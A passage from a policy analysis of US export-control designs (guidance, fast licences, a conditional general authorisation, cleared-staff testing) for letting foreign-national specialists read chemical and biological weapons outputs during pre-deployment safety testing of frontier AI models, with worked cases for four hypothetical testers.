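| Conditional general authorisation | No wait, or a short notice period | Anyone who qualifies, including late arrivals | Notices, logs and audits | Higher, unless conditions cover all staff |
| Government or cleared staff | Depends on government capacity | Few models, but even classified questions | Direct | Lowest |

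Guidance would be the quickest to introduce. It could state that a safety test isn't "support" for a weapons programme and explain how to classify a file of short answers. It could also settle whether a login needs permission, since Harvard Law Review doubts that it does. A company can already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion on whether a transaction needs a licence or is likely to get one, but the bureau warns that its opinion doesn't bind it to issue the licence. Guidance also can't remove a licence requirement that the regulations clearly impose.

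Fast multi-year licences would still require individual review. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times but don't propose a specific time limit. To meet a limit, BIS and DDTC would probably need more staff or have to process evaluators' applications ahead of others. Applicants would still struggle to define the technical scope.

A conditional general authorisation would work best for people who join at short notice, though it would take the most drafting. BIS could publish its part quickly if it followed the procedure it used for the November chip rule, but its exception for cybersecurity work took almost seven years. DDTC would have to write a separate exemption for biological agents. If only BIS acted, the weaponisation material would still need individual approval.

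The government now evaluates frontier models itself before deployment under an agreement with CAISI, according to the CHRO Association, a group for human-resources executives. President Trump's June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. The order also directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The voluntary process gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release, less than the six weeks in the example.

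Hopkins and colleagues called CAISI's in-house testing "unscalable" in October 2025. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and create a testing programme involving the national laboratories. More money would help, but the developer's engineers would still have to fix the model. Any who were foreign persons would need either permission to read the transcripts or an unclassified summary like the one NNSA gave Anthropic.

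### The four testers again

The table shows what each of the four testers could read in a six-week test if the agencies promised to answer evaluation applications within 14 days and the conditional authorisation covered people from a list of friendly countries.

| Tester | Guidance alone | Fast licences | Conditional authorisation | Cleared staff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British employee | Pathogens only | Everything after two weeks | Everything | Nothing |
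| Indian employee | Pathogens only | Everything after two weeks, if approved | Toxins probably; modified agents doubtful | Nothing |
| Permanent resident born in China | Everything | Everything | Everything | Probably nothing |
| Canadian contractor in Toronto | Pathogens only | Everything after two weeks | Everything, if it covers contractors abroad | Nothing |

Guidance wouldn't give these four people access to any new material, but it would remove a legal worry for the three in San Francisco, who all count as US persons under the rule against supporting weapons programmes. The Canadian, who works in Toronto, doesn't count as a US person under that rule.

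With fast licences, the three foreign specialists would have four weeks with the toxin and weaponisation material in the first test. In later tests they would have all six weeks, as long as the licences still covered the work. Officials would also have reviewed each specialist. For a stable team like this one, a general authorisation would add only two weeks of access, all in the first test.

The Indian employee is the hardest case for a conditional authorisation. If BIS based its country list on Australia Group membership, India would be on it. DDTC's country exemptions cover only Canada, Britain and Australia, so adding India for information about modified biological agents would be a big step. OpenAI's version has no country limit, so the Indian employee would qualify by passing whatever vetting the agencies accepted.

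Whether a general authorisation would cover the Canadian contractor depends more on its wording than on the country. The quantum licence, the closest precedent, is for a company's own foreign staff in the United States, so a CBRN authorisation modelled on it would exclude someone who works alone in Toronto. Lehane asked for an authorisation that covers ordinary exports as well as deemed exports, which would include this contractor, but an American auditor would find it harder to check a home office in another country. The company could reduce the risk by letting the contractor view transcripts on the company's servers without downloading them.

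Using only cleared staff would make this team worse off. The government normally grants security clearances only to US citizens, so even the permanent resident would probably lose access that the law now allows. Government-commissioned testing wouldn't have to be so strict, because Exception GOV might let a contract name the British employee as a reader of the toxin material. For most biology, a clearance requirement would exclude people for no good reason.

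The designs work best together. Guidance could come first because it needs few resources and settles the "support" question, which no licence exception can currently resolve. Fast licences suit the regular foreign staff. BIS could then try a general authorisation for the two toxin entries, limited to Australia Group nationals, named testers and a fixed period. That would cover three of the six combinations that now need permission, without involving DDTC. If the audits went well, DDTC would have some evidence to consider before it exempted anything about weaponisation.

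BIS could still override any of these arrangements by sending one company an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown called the June controls on Anthropic unprecedented and thought they had created uncertainty across the AI industry. A new authorisation should therefore specify what happens to a test in progress if a letter arrives, so that the company doesn't have to lock out the people repairing the model.

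### Cases that would still need individual review

Chinese nationals would need individual review under almost any version of a general authorisation. Just Security notes that the EAR have no exception for them like those for nationals of partner countries, and that ITAR policy is to deny licences for them. It expects companies to keep some of them away from tests designed to produce weapons information, while letting them use models for other work. A British specialist who was once an Iranian citizen could face a similar problem under the ITAR's nationality test. The agencies would have to decide whether "low-risk jurisdiction" means the specialist's present country or every country they have belonged to.

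People whose screening reveals a worrying connection should also go through the ordinary process, because a company may not be able to tell whether, for example, a relative's job at a foreign state laboratory matters.

Some material is too dangerous to release under a standing permission, whoever reads it. In their separate proposal for pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues set stricter controls for data that could give an AI model more dangerous abilities. A testing authorisation could similarly exclude anything close to a complete, workable plan for a weapon. If a model produced such an answer, the tester would stop, restrict the file and report it. Officials would then decide who else could read it. Because a company can't screen for such answers in advance, the foreign tester who prompted one would already have seen it. The authorisation would therefore have to protect the company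 for that first release.

Access to the weights or to a version without safeguards also deserves separate approval, because it isn't limited to a fixed set of answers.

Nuclear tests would need separate arrangements with the Energy Department, and transfers between foreign countries might still need a British or German licence.

No authorisation should cover a company that knows or suspects that a tester wants to help a weapons programme. CSET points out that the EAR have prohibited exports made with that kind of knowledge for more than 30 years. A company with such a suspicion should call the government instead of looking for an exception.
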